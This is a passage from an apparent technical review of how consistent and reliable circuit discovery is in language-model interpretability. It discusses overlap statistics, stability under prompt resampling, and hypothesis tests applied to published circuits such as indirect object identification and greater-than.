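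The average index was 0.14. Mahale calculates that this is about 45 times 0.0031, the chance level for two circuits of the median size, 200 edges. This ratio is too high because the average includes many pairs of large circuits, which overlap more by chance. Two random circuits of 10,000 edges, for example, have an index of 0.18. With the actual sizes of every pair, chance would give an average of about 0.023, so the observed overlap is about six times chance. If every specification had ranked the edges in the same order, the average would have been about 0.29. Garg's formula, with 0.023 as the floor and 0.29 as the ceiling, places the observed average a little over 40% of the way between them, so the circuits agree a good deal more than "nearly disjoint" would suggest.

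It is fairest to compare the statements between circuits of the same size. Mahale also drew random circuits of each size and ran them through the same program.

| Edges in the circuit | Circuits found | Pairs with different statements | Same, for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

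Across all pairs of equal-sized circuits, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. The discovered circuits are therefore more consistent than chance, but they still often imply different locations for the behaviour in the model. A significance test against random circuits would have shown only their advantage over chance.

The 27% combines circuits of different sizes. A random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 attention heads and other components, so it always produces the same statement. The largest discovered circuits also always produce the same statement, and this agreement has little to do with the task. Without the circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, the disagreement rates are about 45% for discovered circuits and 70% for random ones. Nearly all of this disagreement is about the layers, so the statements really conflict.

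The results depend on Mahale's choice of program for writing the statements. Other cut-offs for the size classes gave rates between 70% and 77%, and leaving size out of the statement gave 57%. Statements that named the most important attention heads, for example, might have agreed more often or less often. The study also covers only one task and one small model from 2019. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

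### Different circuits for one mechanism

Circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model sees a sequence of words such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture, which made five conditions. For each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits per condition, 75 in all. Their method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's output.

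Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. The gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models, and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero in each. Someone who stopped after this comparison could have reported a statistically significant finding that the models process rare and common words with different circuits.

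Makou and colleagues then took the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. The average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the added edges' own band. If those edges did something specific to rare words, the gain should have been much larger for rare words. A core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges specific to one band were also unstable, with only 1–2% appearing in all three extractions.

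A small but statistically significant advantage for the edges' own band remained. It disappeared when the researchers set the missing activations to zero or to their average instead of taking them from a corrupted prompt, so it probably came from the method. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained six small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests did find different circuits with different functions in these networks.

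The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger. It is also not very surprising that a model copies rare and common words the same way. Their result is good evidence that different edges don't imply different mechanisms, but it doesn't show that Mahale's circuits share a mechanism.

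Mahale used their measures to find out. Two circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right 60.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result was 0.015, which implies an expected agreement of 59.7%. Circuits with the same accuracy got almost unrelated sets of prompts right. Mahale concludes that these circuits aren't interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

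This is a fair conclusion about the pool as a whole, but many of the circuits may not perform the task. Accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. If a correct answer means preferring the right name to the other one, 51% is about what guessing would give, and we shouldn't expect guesses to agree. Such circuits could still pass on the comprehensiveness metric, which requires only that the model does worse without them. By contrast, Makou and colleagues compared circuits that nearly all recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. On their copying task, a gradient method similar to Mahale's recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy in the larger models, with circuits the same size as ACDC's.

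The largest circuits in Mahale's study agreed on 92% of prompts. Their kappa was still below 0.05, but because the circuits made so few errors, this mainly shows that the errors fell on different prompts. Makou and colleagues tested whether edges from one circuit work in another, which would be a better test of whether these circuits share a mechanism.

### What changes with new prompts

Even with fixed settings, a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* traces this to how much the importance of a single edge varies between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching an edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half the mean effect. For faster gradient estimates of this effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

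The researchers averaged these estimates over a dataset, selected a circuit, and repeated this on 100 bootstrap samples, which are datasets made by drawing prompts from the original with replacement. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. The index was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling the prompts should produce about as much variation as drawing new datasets of the same size, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 suggests that something else differed between these experiments. This makes the exact figures hard to interpret, but a stable method would have scored near 1 in all three experiments.

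Changing the settings had larger effects. Seven configurations each produced a circuit for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Six of the circuits matched the full model about equally well, giving a different answer on 19–20% of prompts, but their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. On the indirect object task, the overlap fell as low as 0.07, but those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their differences reveal little about how the model does the task.

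The paper tentatively recommends an average index above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples before calling a circuit stable. This would be useful to report, much like repeated scoring of feature descriptions, but it would not catch the disagreement Mahale found, because two specifications could each give the same circuit every time and still differ from each other. The paper also notes that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. Some of the variation may come from small datasets or rough estimates, which researchers can improve.

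### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

A different approach is to take one finished circuit and test whether it has the properties that a circuit should have. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should beat each other about equally often on random examples.
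- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining model should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than an edge from a random path that the researchers add to the circuit. This test uses a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into small networks and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones.

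| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Built in: computing a proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name in code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

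The null hypothesis in the first two tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the data fail to reject this. More data therefore make the tests harder to pass, as Meehl recommended. A pass on few examples is weak evidence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real defect. Given enough data, the independence test will detect even a small trace of the model's ability that remains after the circuit is removed, so a failure doesn't show that the circuit is bad. The minimality failures are more informative because the researchers measured their size. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the indirect object circuit's, with little effect on how closely each circuit matched the model.

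The two circuits that failed every other test matched the full model more closely than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. To pass this test, a circuit had to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits. Random circuits are easy to beat because leaving out a few essential edges can ruin the result. The comparison is good evidence that the published circuits contain the essential edges, but a circuit can pass even if it also contains many edges it doesn't need.

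For the greater-than and indirect object tasks, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit by.

Comparing a circuit with random edges also can't show whether the circuit is specific to one task, because most random edges matter little for any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore compares circuits for different tasks with each other. It finds a few important task-specific components, but most of each circuit is shared with the circuits for other tasks. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour, and be needed for it, even though most of its parts aren't specific to that behaviour.
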